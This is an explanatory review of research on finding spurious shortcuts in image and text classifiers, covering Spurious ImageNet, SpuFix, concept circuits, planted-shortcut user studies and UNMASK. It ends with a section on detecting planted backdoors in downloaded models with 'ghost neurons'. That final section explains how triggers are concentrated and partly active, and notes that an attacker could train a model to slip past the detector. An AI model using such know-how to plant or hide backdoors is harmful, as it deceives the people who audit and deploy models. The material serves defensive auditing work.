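Reviewing a class took about 45 seconds, and reviewing all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second person looked only at marked components, so this check could remove false alarms but couldn't find components the researcher had missed.

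### Pictures with the cue and no object

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful shortcut. In a spurious class extension, the model applies a label to pictures that contain the cue but no object of that class. For example, it labels graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". In a spurious shared feature, the cue appears with two classes but is more common in one of them. Water jets, for example, appear with both fireboats and fountains. The model then mislabels pictures of the other class. These mistakes lower its ordinary test accuracy, unlike those from a class extension.

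A hummingbird feeder can lead the classifier to predict "hummingbird" when the picture contains no animal, and to predict it instead of "bee" when bees are sitting on the feeder. The researchers note that parts of these feeders imitate flowers, which appear in pictures of both hummingbirds and bees.

To check that the shortcuts work on real photographs, the researchers sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages by *α* and looked for ones that showed the cue without the object. They also ran three ordinary classifiers on these pictures. Although they had searched with only the robust model, they found dozens of pictures per cue that all four models mislabelled in the same way. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, and many of the pictures they found there for that component showed red flowers, so they added feeder photographs from Flickr.

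They turned this check into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 classes. Two people had to agree that each picture contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to give the wrong label. The test set therefore can't measure how often a model mislabels a typical feeder photograph, because it includes only pictures that at least two classifiers had already mislabeled.

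For each class, the AUC is the chance that a model gives the class a higher probability on a random real picture of it than on a random picture with only the cue. The mAUC is the mean over the 100 classes, and a model that ignored the cues should score close to 1. The table includes results for SpuFix, a correction described below.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy | mAUC | mAUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
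| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Larger image collections, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

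ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, such as flags and bird feeders, are separate classes in it, so a network trained on it has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. This is probably why ViT-B's score rose from 0.850 to 0.917 with extra training on ImageNet-21k. The score was even higher, 0.931, before the final round of training on ordinary ImageNet.

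The mAUC can make a model look safer than it is, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. One version of ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill as "quill". It was just a little less confident on them than on pictures of real quills. For "puck", it gave the wrong label on every picture. Pucks are tiny or invisible in many of ImageNet's puck photographs, so the model seems to have learned to recognise ice hockey.

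### Removing the shortcuts with SpuFix

Since the components add up to the logit, an auditor can subtract the bad ones without retraining the model. SpuFix does this for every component that the labellers marked as spurious:

corrected logit = logit − sum over spurious components of max(α_l, 0)

If the first component in the two-neuron example were a shortcut, SpuFix would lower the logit by 2.66. It doesn't change negative contributions, because a low value of a feeder component doesn't necessarily mean the opposite of "feeder". It also doesn't change the class average, so anything the cue adds to the logit on an average hummingbird picture remains.

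Other classifiers have different neurons, so the components can't be transferred directly, and Neuhaus and colleagues look for a matching direction in each new model. They run the new model on the training pictures of the class, take the deviations of that model's products, and average them, weighting each picture by its *α* in the original model. The resulting direction represents what changes in the new model when the cue appears. Matched directions may overlap, so the method separates their contributions before subtracting them.

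On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mAUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Part of that loss may be harmless, because the usual cropping removes the object from some test pictures of classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", and a model can get those right only by using the surroundings.

The gains were much smaller on stronger models, often below 0.01, but accuracy also barely changed. The gains may be smaller because a matched direction captures only part of how the new model uses the cue. The stronger models also had less room to improve.

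This evaluation is somewhat circular because the researchers used the same *α* values to find the test pictures and to correct the model. They therefore collected 30 more pictures by hand, ten each of feeders without hummingbirds, canal scenes without gondolas, and US flags without flagpoles. The robust model gave the shortcut label to 21 of the 30 before the correction and 7 after. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the benefit extends beyond the test set.

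### How much did the Salient ImageNet search miss?

Singla and Feizi's search had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala" and "freight car". Their method therefore found a spurious feature in only 54% of these classes, all of which have a known harmful shortcut. It may have found the known shortcut in even fewer, since the two searches could have found different cues in the same class.

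The 54% is only a rough measure of recall, though. The searches used different robust models, and one model may have learned a shortcut that the other did not. One search examined five neurons per class and the other ten components. Crowd workers decided by majority whether a feature was off the object, while Neuhaus and colleagues required evidence that the cue was harmful and agreement between two people.

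Class coverage may also explain part of the gap, depending on which annotations Neuhaus and colleagues used for the comparison. Singla and Feizi originally examined 232 classes, so they could have missed some of the 46 because those were not included. However, Neuhaus and colleagues credit the earlier search with 630 features in 357 classes, which are the figures for its extension to all 1,000 classes. If they used the extended annotations, coverage explains none of the gap.

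The comparison also leaves out classes that only the extended Salient ImageNet search flagged, because all 100 classes came from the neural PCA search. The Salient ImageNet search flagged 357 classes and neural PCA flagged 233, so at least 124 classes appear only on the Salient ImageNet list. Some of these classes may have real but harmless shortcuts, while others may have harmful shortcuts that neural PCA missed.

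A rough calculation gives a sense of how incomplete both lists could be. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals are in both. If the 100 classes are typical of the 233, about 126 classes are on both lists, and the same method gives

357 × 233 / 126 ≈ 660 classes with a shortcut

The method wrongly assumes that the two searches looked for the same thing and that their misses were unrelated. Both searches used the last layer of a robust ResNet-50, so they probably missed some of the same shortcuts, which would make the estimate too low. The crowd workers used a looser standard, which would make the estimate too high as a count of harmful shortcuts. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning against treating either list as complete. Agreement between the lists was also modest, since the extended search flagged 36% of all ImageNet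 classes and 54% of those with a known harmful shortcut.

For a fairer comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues ran neural PCA on Singla and Feizi's own robust model and took the top five components. For "hummingbird", the components revealed the feeder, but the top five neurons did not. The neurons often duplicated each other, which left fewer distinct features among the five. For "badger", three of the five neurons had exactly the same top five pictures.

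The crowd workers also labelled the duplicate neurons inconsistently. Four of the five neurons for "groom" showed nearly the same thing, but the workers judged three of them spurious and one a proper part of the class. Some of the gap between the searches therefore comes from the labelling, and a better ranking wouldn't remove that part.

### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Both searches needed a person to look at thousands of features. In September 2026, Chen, Li and Peng proposed a way to flag shortcuts in vision transformers without human labels (*"World Knowledge" in the Weights*). They train a cross-layer transcoder on the model and use the transcoder's weights to link latents in earlier layers to latents in later ones. They call the resulting network of links a concept circuit.

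Each latent reads along a fixed direction. The weight from latent *s* to latent *t* measures how well the direction that *t* reads lines up with the vectors that *s* writes:

weight(s → t) = (sum of the vectors s writes to the layers before t) · (direction t reads)

This needs no images, but the weight can be large by accident when two latents are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by how often the two are active together to get the strength of the link.

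The method for finding shortcuts first picks the latent with the most influence on a class's logit. It then measures how often each earlier latent is active together with this class latent on pictures of the class. The pictures come from three datasets, because a cue that is common in ImageNet may be rarer elsewhere. An earlier latent counts as a shortcut if it has a strong link to the class latent but is seldom active alongside it. If the link is strong and the two are often active together, the method treats the earlier latent as a genuine part of the class.

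The researchers tested the links by ablation. For each of 50 random ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten latents most strongly linked to that class with their average values and measured accuracy on the class.

| Latents ablated | CLIP | Supervised ViT | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Top ten by overlap alone | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Top ten by weight alone | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
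| Top ten by link strength | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The combined score finds latents that affect accuracy. But the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish shortcuts from proper features, because removing the latents for a bird's wings and beak would also lower accuracy.

The evidence for that part is thin. Chen and colleagues show shortcuts for only two classes, graffiti for "freight car" and the feeder for "hummingbird", and Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported both. Finding known shortcuts is a reasonable first check, but it gives no estimate of how many others the method would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

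The rule probably misses some shortcuts and flags some features that are not shortcuts. If ice-hockey players appear in nearly every picture of a puck in all three datasets, the rule would count them as part of the class. A latent for an unusual but genuine form of the object could look like a shortcut because it is rarely active. Large accidental weights are also most likely between latents that are seldom active together, which is where the rule searches for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting the latents requires human inspection, so a person still has to check what the method flags.

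They also used the circuits to correct a classifier on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs most waterbirds with water and most landbirds with land. They built one circuit from pictures with water backgrounds and another from pictures with land backgrounds. Latents that appear in both circuits should represent the birds, so they kept those and ablated the rest.

| Correction | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
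|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active latents ablated | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder, same procedure | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| SpLiCE, with land concepts picked by hand | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE changes only the model's final representation, while the circuits allow changes in earlier layers too. The improvement on waterbirds is large, and accuracy on landbirds falls only a little. But the procedure starts with pictures sorted by background, so someone must already know that the background is the problem. It removes a known shortcut, and the result doesn't add to the evidence that concept circuits can discover new ones.

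### Shortcuts in more recent models

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used the Spurious ImageNet test to measure a repair based on an audit of one image per class. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer and studied seven classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they took an image containing the shortcut cue, traced the three most important latents in each layer, and picked the one that represented the cue. For "freight car", this was a graffiti latent in a late layer.

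Ablating one latent per class raised the mean AUC on the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix reached 0.917 on the same classes, but it needs the whole training set for each class. The seven classes may be easier to repair than most, since SpuFix raised the mean AUC by 0.063 on them, compared with less than 0.01 for similar transformers over all 100 classes. The experiment shows that the latent could be found by researchers who knew which cue to look for. It doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know the cue would have noticed it.

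Many current systems answer questions about pictures instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the mAUC doesn't apply to them directly. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested such multimodal models on the 100 Spurious ImageNet classes, and later added Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from February 2026. For each class, GPT-4 suggested objects that often accompany the target, and an object detector sorted pictures by whether they contained each object. The researchers then asked the model whether the target was in each picture and kept the object that made the most difference to its answers.

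| Model | Sees the absent object, cue present | Sees the absent object, cue missing | Recognises the real object, cue present | Recognises the real object, cue missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% | 1.9% | 97.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 9.0% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 83.8% |

These figures come from the strongest cue found for each model and class, so they overstate the effect of a typical cue. For the same reason, Hosseini and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not carry over to the strongest ones, although the newest of the three clearly still relies on shortcuts.

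The researchers also tested Qwen2-VL, Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-1.6 on the Spurious ImageNet pictures. The models reported the absent object as present in 9.5–12.5% of cases. Warning them about the specific misleading cue lowered the rates to 4.8–10.3%, but a general instruction to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds raised the rates to 15.1–24.6%.

The reason may lie partly in the vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of one such encoder. The classifiers had an average accuracy gap of about 6 percentage points between pictures with and without the cue, similar to the gap for Qwen2-VL as a whole. An auditor could therefore look for some of these shortcuts in the encoder, using much the same methods as for an ImageNet classifier.

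The training data probably still play a large part. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) scored how much three transformers relied on regions outside the object. One was trained with labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were trained on images alone. Many ImageNet classes had high scores in all three. Some of those scores reflect wrong labels or very small objects, so a high score is a reason to check the images before attributing it to the model.

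## Whether an auditor finds a shortcut nobody has named

The ImageNet searches found shortcuts that nobody had listed beforehand, but nobody knows how many they missed. Adebayo and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by planting the shortcuts themselves. They then checked whether explanations of the models revealed the shortcuts, both to an auditor who knew what to look for and to one who didn't.

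### Models with a planted shortcut

The models had three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. For each faulty model, the researchers altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. They counted the tag and the stripes as visible cues and the blur as non-visible. On the hand X-rays, the altered class was usually "pre-puberty".

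To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the altered class. They then added the cue:

spurious score = share of these images that the model now assigns to the altered class

A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal only if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. In the faulty models, the cue was therefore nearly always enough to produce the label, which makes these harmful shortcuts like the bird feeder. The experiment doesn't cover models in which a cue raises confidence only slightly.

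### Results by method and by cue

Adebayo and colleagues tested four saliency methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the resulting maps using a standard index of visual similarity, treating 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays and lists guided backpropagation separately because it behaved differently.

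| Measure | Maps compared | Tag, first three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, first three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on images with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and normal models on images without the cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
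| False alarm | Faulty and normal models on images with the cue | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

A high score is good on the first measure and bad on the other two. When the tag was in the picture, the faulty model's maps highlighted it fairly well. The maps mostly didn't highlight the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

Normal models' maps also highlighted the tag. In the dog task, normal models' plain gradient maps had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 for the faulty models'. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have had no good reason to conclude that the model depended on it.

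The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.35–0.39 is weak, so the faulty and normal models' maps differed on clean images. But any two separately trained models might differ that much, and the measure doesn't include a comparison between two normal models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), a reply to the study, also found that maps of pure noise could score 0.965 on the known-signal measure. Adebayo and colleagues had reported a similarity close to zero for random images. The two teams probably scaled their maps differently, so the absolute values are a weak basis for any conclusion.

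TCAV, which tests a concept that the user supplies, separated faulty models from normal ones when the concept was the tag or the stripes, but not when it was the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, faulty and normal models had similar scores for all three cues. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the saliency methods.

Influence functions rank training images by how much each one affected the model's result on a particular image. When that image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it in faulty models than in normal ones, even when the cue was the blur. This difference did not appear for images without the cue. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class was also higher in faulty models, so an auditor who used that share as a sign of quality would have trusted the faulty models more.

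The researchers also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts first. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious cues. About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The table shows the median ratings.

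| Explanation shown | Not told, normal model | Not told, faulty model | Told, normal model | Told, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about the cues rejected the faulty model. The researchers concluded that only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues that participants already knew about.

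The medians support a weaker conclusion about TCAV. Participants who saw its scores rated the faulty model one point below the normal one, whether or not they had been told about the cues. Being told lowered both ratings by a point, so the warning may have made people more sceptical in general without helping them tell the models apart. The ratings are also noisy. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the normal one. The finding that uninformed participants didn't reject faulty models is better supported than the ranking of the methods.

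### Why the explanations look normal

If none of the inspected X-rays has a tag, a feature that detects the tag contributes nothing, like the inactive trigger unit in the hummingbird example. The contributions come from features that detect bones and joints, as they would in a normal model, so inspecting more X-rays without tags doesn't reveal the shortcut.

Measuring each feature's contribution from its class average partly avoids this problem. Suppose the tag feature has a weight of 1.5 for "pre-puberty" and an average activation of 2.0 on that class's training images. On an X-ray without a tag, its contribution is 1.5 × (0 − 2.0) = −3.0. An auditor who also ranks the most negative contributions would see that a feature usually active for that class is inactive. But computing the average requires images with the tag, and an auditor who has those could inspect them directly.

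A shortcut can leave other traces in deeper layers and in pixel maps when a model processes clean images. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether a computer could detect these traces. For each of three planted cues (a square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty model, and tested it on explanations from models it hadn't seen.

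With integrated-gradients maps of clean images from the altered class, the classifier was 99–100% accurate on one set of shapes and 84–90% on the other. Even with maps of clean images from unrelated classes, it was 98–100% accurate on the first set and 59–69% on the second. Guessing would give 50%. People could see no obvious sign of the fault in these maps.

An explanation can therefore contain information about an unseen shortcut, at least for toy images. That information would be hard to use in an audit, because the classifier was trained on 140 models, half of which had the shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone auditing one model for an unknown fault has no such examples.

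### What differed in the ImageNet searches

The ImageNet searches avoided the problem of silent features by using the training pictures. They also covered internal features, and most of the shortcuts they found were visible objects such as feeders and flagpoles. Any of these differences could explain why the searches succeeded where the participants in the 2022 study failed.

The best-supported condition is that the inspected images contain the cue. Adebayo and colleagues tested this directly, and for visible cues the explanations were much more informative when the cue was present. Sorting a large collection by a feature's activation makes this condition easier to meet. If a cue appears in 10 of a class's 1,000 pictures, an auditor who looks at 20 random ones has an 82% chance of seeing none. Sorting all 1,000 by the activation of a feature that detects the cue puts those 10 first, but the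 auditor will see them only if the feature ranks high enough to be inspected.

None of these studies varied the number of images per class, so the benefit of inspecting many is plausible but unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from audio classifiers. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained five classifiers on recordings in which a target sound came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four learned the accompanying sound as a shortcut.

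The researchers masked short segments of each clip to find the parts that mattered most, had six audio models describe those parts, and had a language model summarise the descriptions from 30 clips per class. The summaries clearly named three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For wind accompanying birdsong, the summary included only "continuous sound". None of the accompanying sounds appeared in the summaries for the five classifiers trained without them, although the clean applause classifier's summary did include "explosion" and "beep". The method needed no list of suspected shortcuts, but the researchers didn't compare 30 clips with a smaller number.

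Researchers have also directly tested whether the visibility of the cue matters. The saliency methods and TCAV failed to detect the blur even when the researchers knew about it. A feature-level audit might do no better, since the images that most activate a blur detector could look like ordinary X-rays to a person. The ImageNet searches relied on people recognising what a set of images had in common, so they were poorly suited to finding cues that are hard to see.

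No one has tested the effect of ranking internal features instead of pixels. TCAV works on internal activations but doesn't rank the features in them. A fair test would give auditors the same faulty models with saliency maps in one condition and ranked features in the other.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a feature-level audit in a similar medical setting. AI agents look at five training X-rays for each sparse-autoencoder latent and score how spurious the latent is as evidence of a collapsed lung. Their instructions mention medical devices, image borders and burned-in text, so the agents are looking for kinds of shortcut someone has already named.

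### False alarms from conspicuous cues

The normal models' maps in the 2022 study highlighted a tag that those models didn't rely on. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Feature salience*. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first, on half of each in the second, and on none of the training images in the third.

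The classifiers trained under the first condition learned a shortcut. Their chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. If an attribution method reflects what a model has learned, it should assign the watermark much more importance in these classifiers than in the others.

Five common methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the watermark had been informative, uninformative or absent in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2–3%. Classifiers that had never seen a watermark gave it the most importance. A simple edge-detection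 filter, which doesn't use the classifier at all, produced similar maps.

The researchers then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The images stayed the same, but the watermark now lowered the area's importance for two methods, and for integrated gradients it did so in the classifiers trained with watermarks. A second experiment changed the overall brightness of pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had been a clue to the class in training.

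These experiments tested input-level attribution, not class-conditional attribution. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so evidence for and against a class counted the same. Classifiers trained with an uninformative watermark may also have benefited from responding to it, because detecting a watermark helps a network discount its effect on the image of the animal underneath. The experiments used a standard convolutional network and each method's default settings.

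Ranking features by activation would probably have the same weakness, since a bright watermark should strongly activate the features that detect it. Ranking by contribution should help at the last layer, because an uninformative cue should have a small class weight. Nobody has run the watermark experiment on such a ranking. An auditor can check a suspicious cue by adding it to other images, as in the spurious score, and seeing whether the label changes.

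### Tracing a decision to the training images

A shortcut that is missing from the test image must still be somewhere in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use this to explain mistakes on clean images. Their method first scores how strongly a training image is related to the test image:

influence = cosine similarity of the two images' loss gradients

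Each gradient describes how changes to the model's weights would affect its error on that image. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the error on one image should also reduce it on the other. The method then takes the gradient of this influence score with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap of the parts of the training image that matter for the test image.

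In their main example, Bacha and George added a red square to the training pictures of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, highlighted the sheep in one such picture, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square.

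Explanations failed in this situation in the 2022 study, but the example here is easy. The square was on the sheep pictures throughout the training set, so an auditor who looked at a few of them would have noticed it anyway. The heatmap's contribution was to show that the square mattered.

A larger experiment varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share grew, the network relied more on the patch and the heatmaps concentrated more on it. But the test images were pictures of ships to which the researchers had added the patch, so this experiment measures how well the method locates a known shortcut. The evidence that it finds shortcuts nobody has named is limited to individual examples.

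Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels affect learning. They kept the top 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset average, and trained the network for one step on the resulting image. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure of influence functions on clean X-rays, because that test measured how many of the top-ranked training images came from the correct class, not whether they had a tag. In the user study, though, people saw influential training images and still gave the normal and faulty models the same median rating. Heatmaps on those images might have helped, but neither study tested this.

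### Proposing and testing shortcuts in text

An auditor can also generate a long list of suspects and test each one. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this for text classifiers. Their method looks for patterns in the text instead of internal features:

1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible shortcuts as short pieces of code that return true or false for any text.
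2. **Filter them statistically.** The method removes duplicates and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. **Screen the classifier.** It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. **Edit the text.** A language model removes the pattern while trying to preserve the meaning, and a second model checks the edit. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the probability of the associated label falls by enough.

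The main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The language model proposed 625 patterns, and ten passed the filters. The editing test confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019. The table shows five of these patterns. The odds ratio measures how much the pattern raises the odds of the label in the data. The drop is in percentage points, apparently for BERT.

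| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Drop after editing | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
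| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the strongest association in the data failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong association. The principle is sound, but this pattern may be a poor example. Its average drop of 7.4 points is similar to drops that passed, and it appears in only about 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few cases.

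Film reviews provided a check for false alarms. Words such as "terrible" and "superb" were strongly associated with the labels, but replacing them without changing the sentiment barely affected BERT's predictions. The editing test confirmed none of the 13 patterns tested.

On a dataset of toxic comments, the test confirmed all ten surviving patterns for both models. Six contained names of demographic groups, such as religions, and together they covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced with nine of the patterns raised its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

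In that dataset, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so they may be a proper cue and not a shortcut, but the editing test can't show which they are.

The MNLI result is also weaker evidence about unknown shortcuts than it seems, because researchers had published the dataset's word-overlap and negation biases years earlier, and the language model that proposed the patterns was probably trained on text describing them. An audit of a new private dataset would be a harder test.

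The edits are imperfect too. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The method often removes several patterns at once, so a measured drop can overstate the effect of any one of them.

The method misses any shortcut that a true-or-false rule can't express, such as a topic or a writing style. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched data on human preferences between chatbot replies, none of the 95 candidates in one category passed the filters. They couldn't tell whether the category had no shortcuts or only ones that their rules couldn't describe.

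## Detecting a backdoor when no input contains the trigger

Someone who downloads a model from a public repository or buys one from a contractor usually gets the weights and perhaps a few test images. If an attacker planted a backdoor, those images almost certainly lack the trigger, so the features that detect the trigger may score zero for every class, like the trigger unit in the hummingbird example.

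The auditor can still detect the backdoor if the trigger features are slightly active on clean inputs. Otherwise, the auditor has to examine the weights directly or search for an input that sets off the backdoor.

### Ghost neurons

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, relied on trigger features being slightly active. The team, from the research institute SRI International, assumed that the auditor has full access to the model and a small set of clean, labelled images. The auditor doesn't know the trigger, its target class or which classes it affects. Their detector uses the neurons in the layer just before the logits:

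1. **Score the neurons for every class.** For each class *k*, average each neuron's contribution to *k* over all the clean images. Most of the images belong to other classes, so *k* is usually a counterfactual class.
2. **Rank them.** If *k* is the backdoor's target, the neurons that detect the trigger should score highly on image after image, even though no image contains the trigger. Sikka and colleagues call these "ghost neurons".
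3. **Excite them.** Starting from the top of the ranking, set more and more neurons to twice the highest activation in the layer. Measure the model's accuracy on the clean images at each step.
4. **Classify the curves.** This gives one curve per class, showing how quickly accuracy falls. A second network, trained on curves from models known to be clean or backdoored, decides which kind of model this is.

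Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has five classes with the same number of test images each. If exciting one neuron makes it label everything "speed limit", accuracy drops to 20%, because it still labels only the real speed-limit signs correctly. A clean model's accuracy can also fall to 20%, since the top-ranked neurons for any class push towards that class, but that should require exciting more of them. With the weights from the hummingbird example, raising the wings feature by 4.0 increases the margin over "bee" by only 1.2, while raising the trigger unit by the same amount increases it by 16.

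These activations are far outside the natural range, which would be a problem if the aim were to explain how the model works. But the second network was also trained on clean models given the same treatment, so it only needs the curves from clean and backdoored models to differ. To handle models with different numbers of classes, it processes each class's curve separately, then keeps the largest value of each resulting measurement across the classes.

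### Why the trigger might be concentrated and partly active

The method works only if the trigger depends on a few neurons and those neurons are partly active on clean inputs.

The argument for concentration starts from what an attacker wants. A useful trigger has to keep working when its colour, size or position changes a little, so the attacker trains the model to withstand such disturbances. Sikka and colleagues analyse a model with two classes, labelled *c* = 1 and *c* = −1. Let *δ* be the most that a disturbance can change a feature's activation. When the model trains on a worst-case disturbance, the weight *w_i* on a feature with activation *z_i* changes in proportion to

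c × z_i − sign(w_i) × δ

For a positive weight towards class 1, this is *z_i* − *δ*. Features that respond to the trigger more strongly than *δ* gain weight, while weaker ones lose it until they no longer matter. If *δ* is 0.3, two trigger features with activations of 1.0 would gain weight, but ten with activations of 0.2 would lose it.

This argument is about weights, not contributions, and it is not specific to triggers. So training a clean model to resist disturbances should also concentrate its ordinary features, which could make its curves look more like those of a backdoored model.

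The evidence that backdoor neurons are partly active without the trigger comes mostly from individual examples. In one backdoored model, the neurons that contributed strongly to the target class on triggered images also did so on clean ones. Heatmaps for one of these neurons highlighted both the trigger and other parts of the picture. Such sharing is plausible because the network already has neurons that raise the target's logit, and the easiest way to learn the backdoor may be to make the trigger activate them. But it isn't guaranteed, since the traffic-sign network that Gu and colleagues backdoored had neurons that were active only when the trigger was present.

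If the trigger neurons don't activate at all on clean images, they get a score of zero, and the detector excites the target class's ordinary neurons instead. Accuracy then falls about as slowly as in a clean model, and the detector misses the backdoor. If the trigger is spread over many neurons, the ranking may be correct, but exciting the top few neurons has little effect. An attacker who knows about the method could try to train a model with either property.

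### Results for ghost neurons

Sikka and colleagues tested the detector on 810 classifiers of handwritten digits and about 3,100 classifiers of artificial traffic signs. The sign classifiers came from the first three rounds of TrojAI, a US government programme. In Round 1, every trigger was a coloured polygon that affected all classes. Rounds 2 and 3 added image-filter triggers and triggers that affected only one or two classes, and increased the number of architectures from 3 to 23. The Round 3 models were also adversarially trained. About half the models in each set had backdoors.

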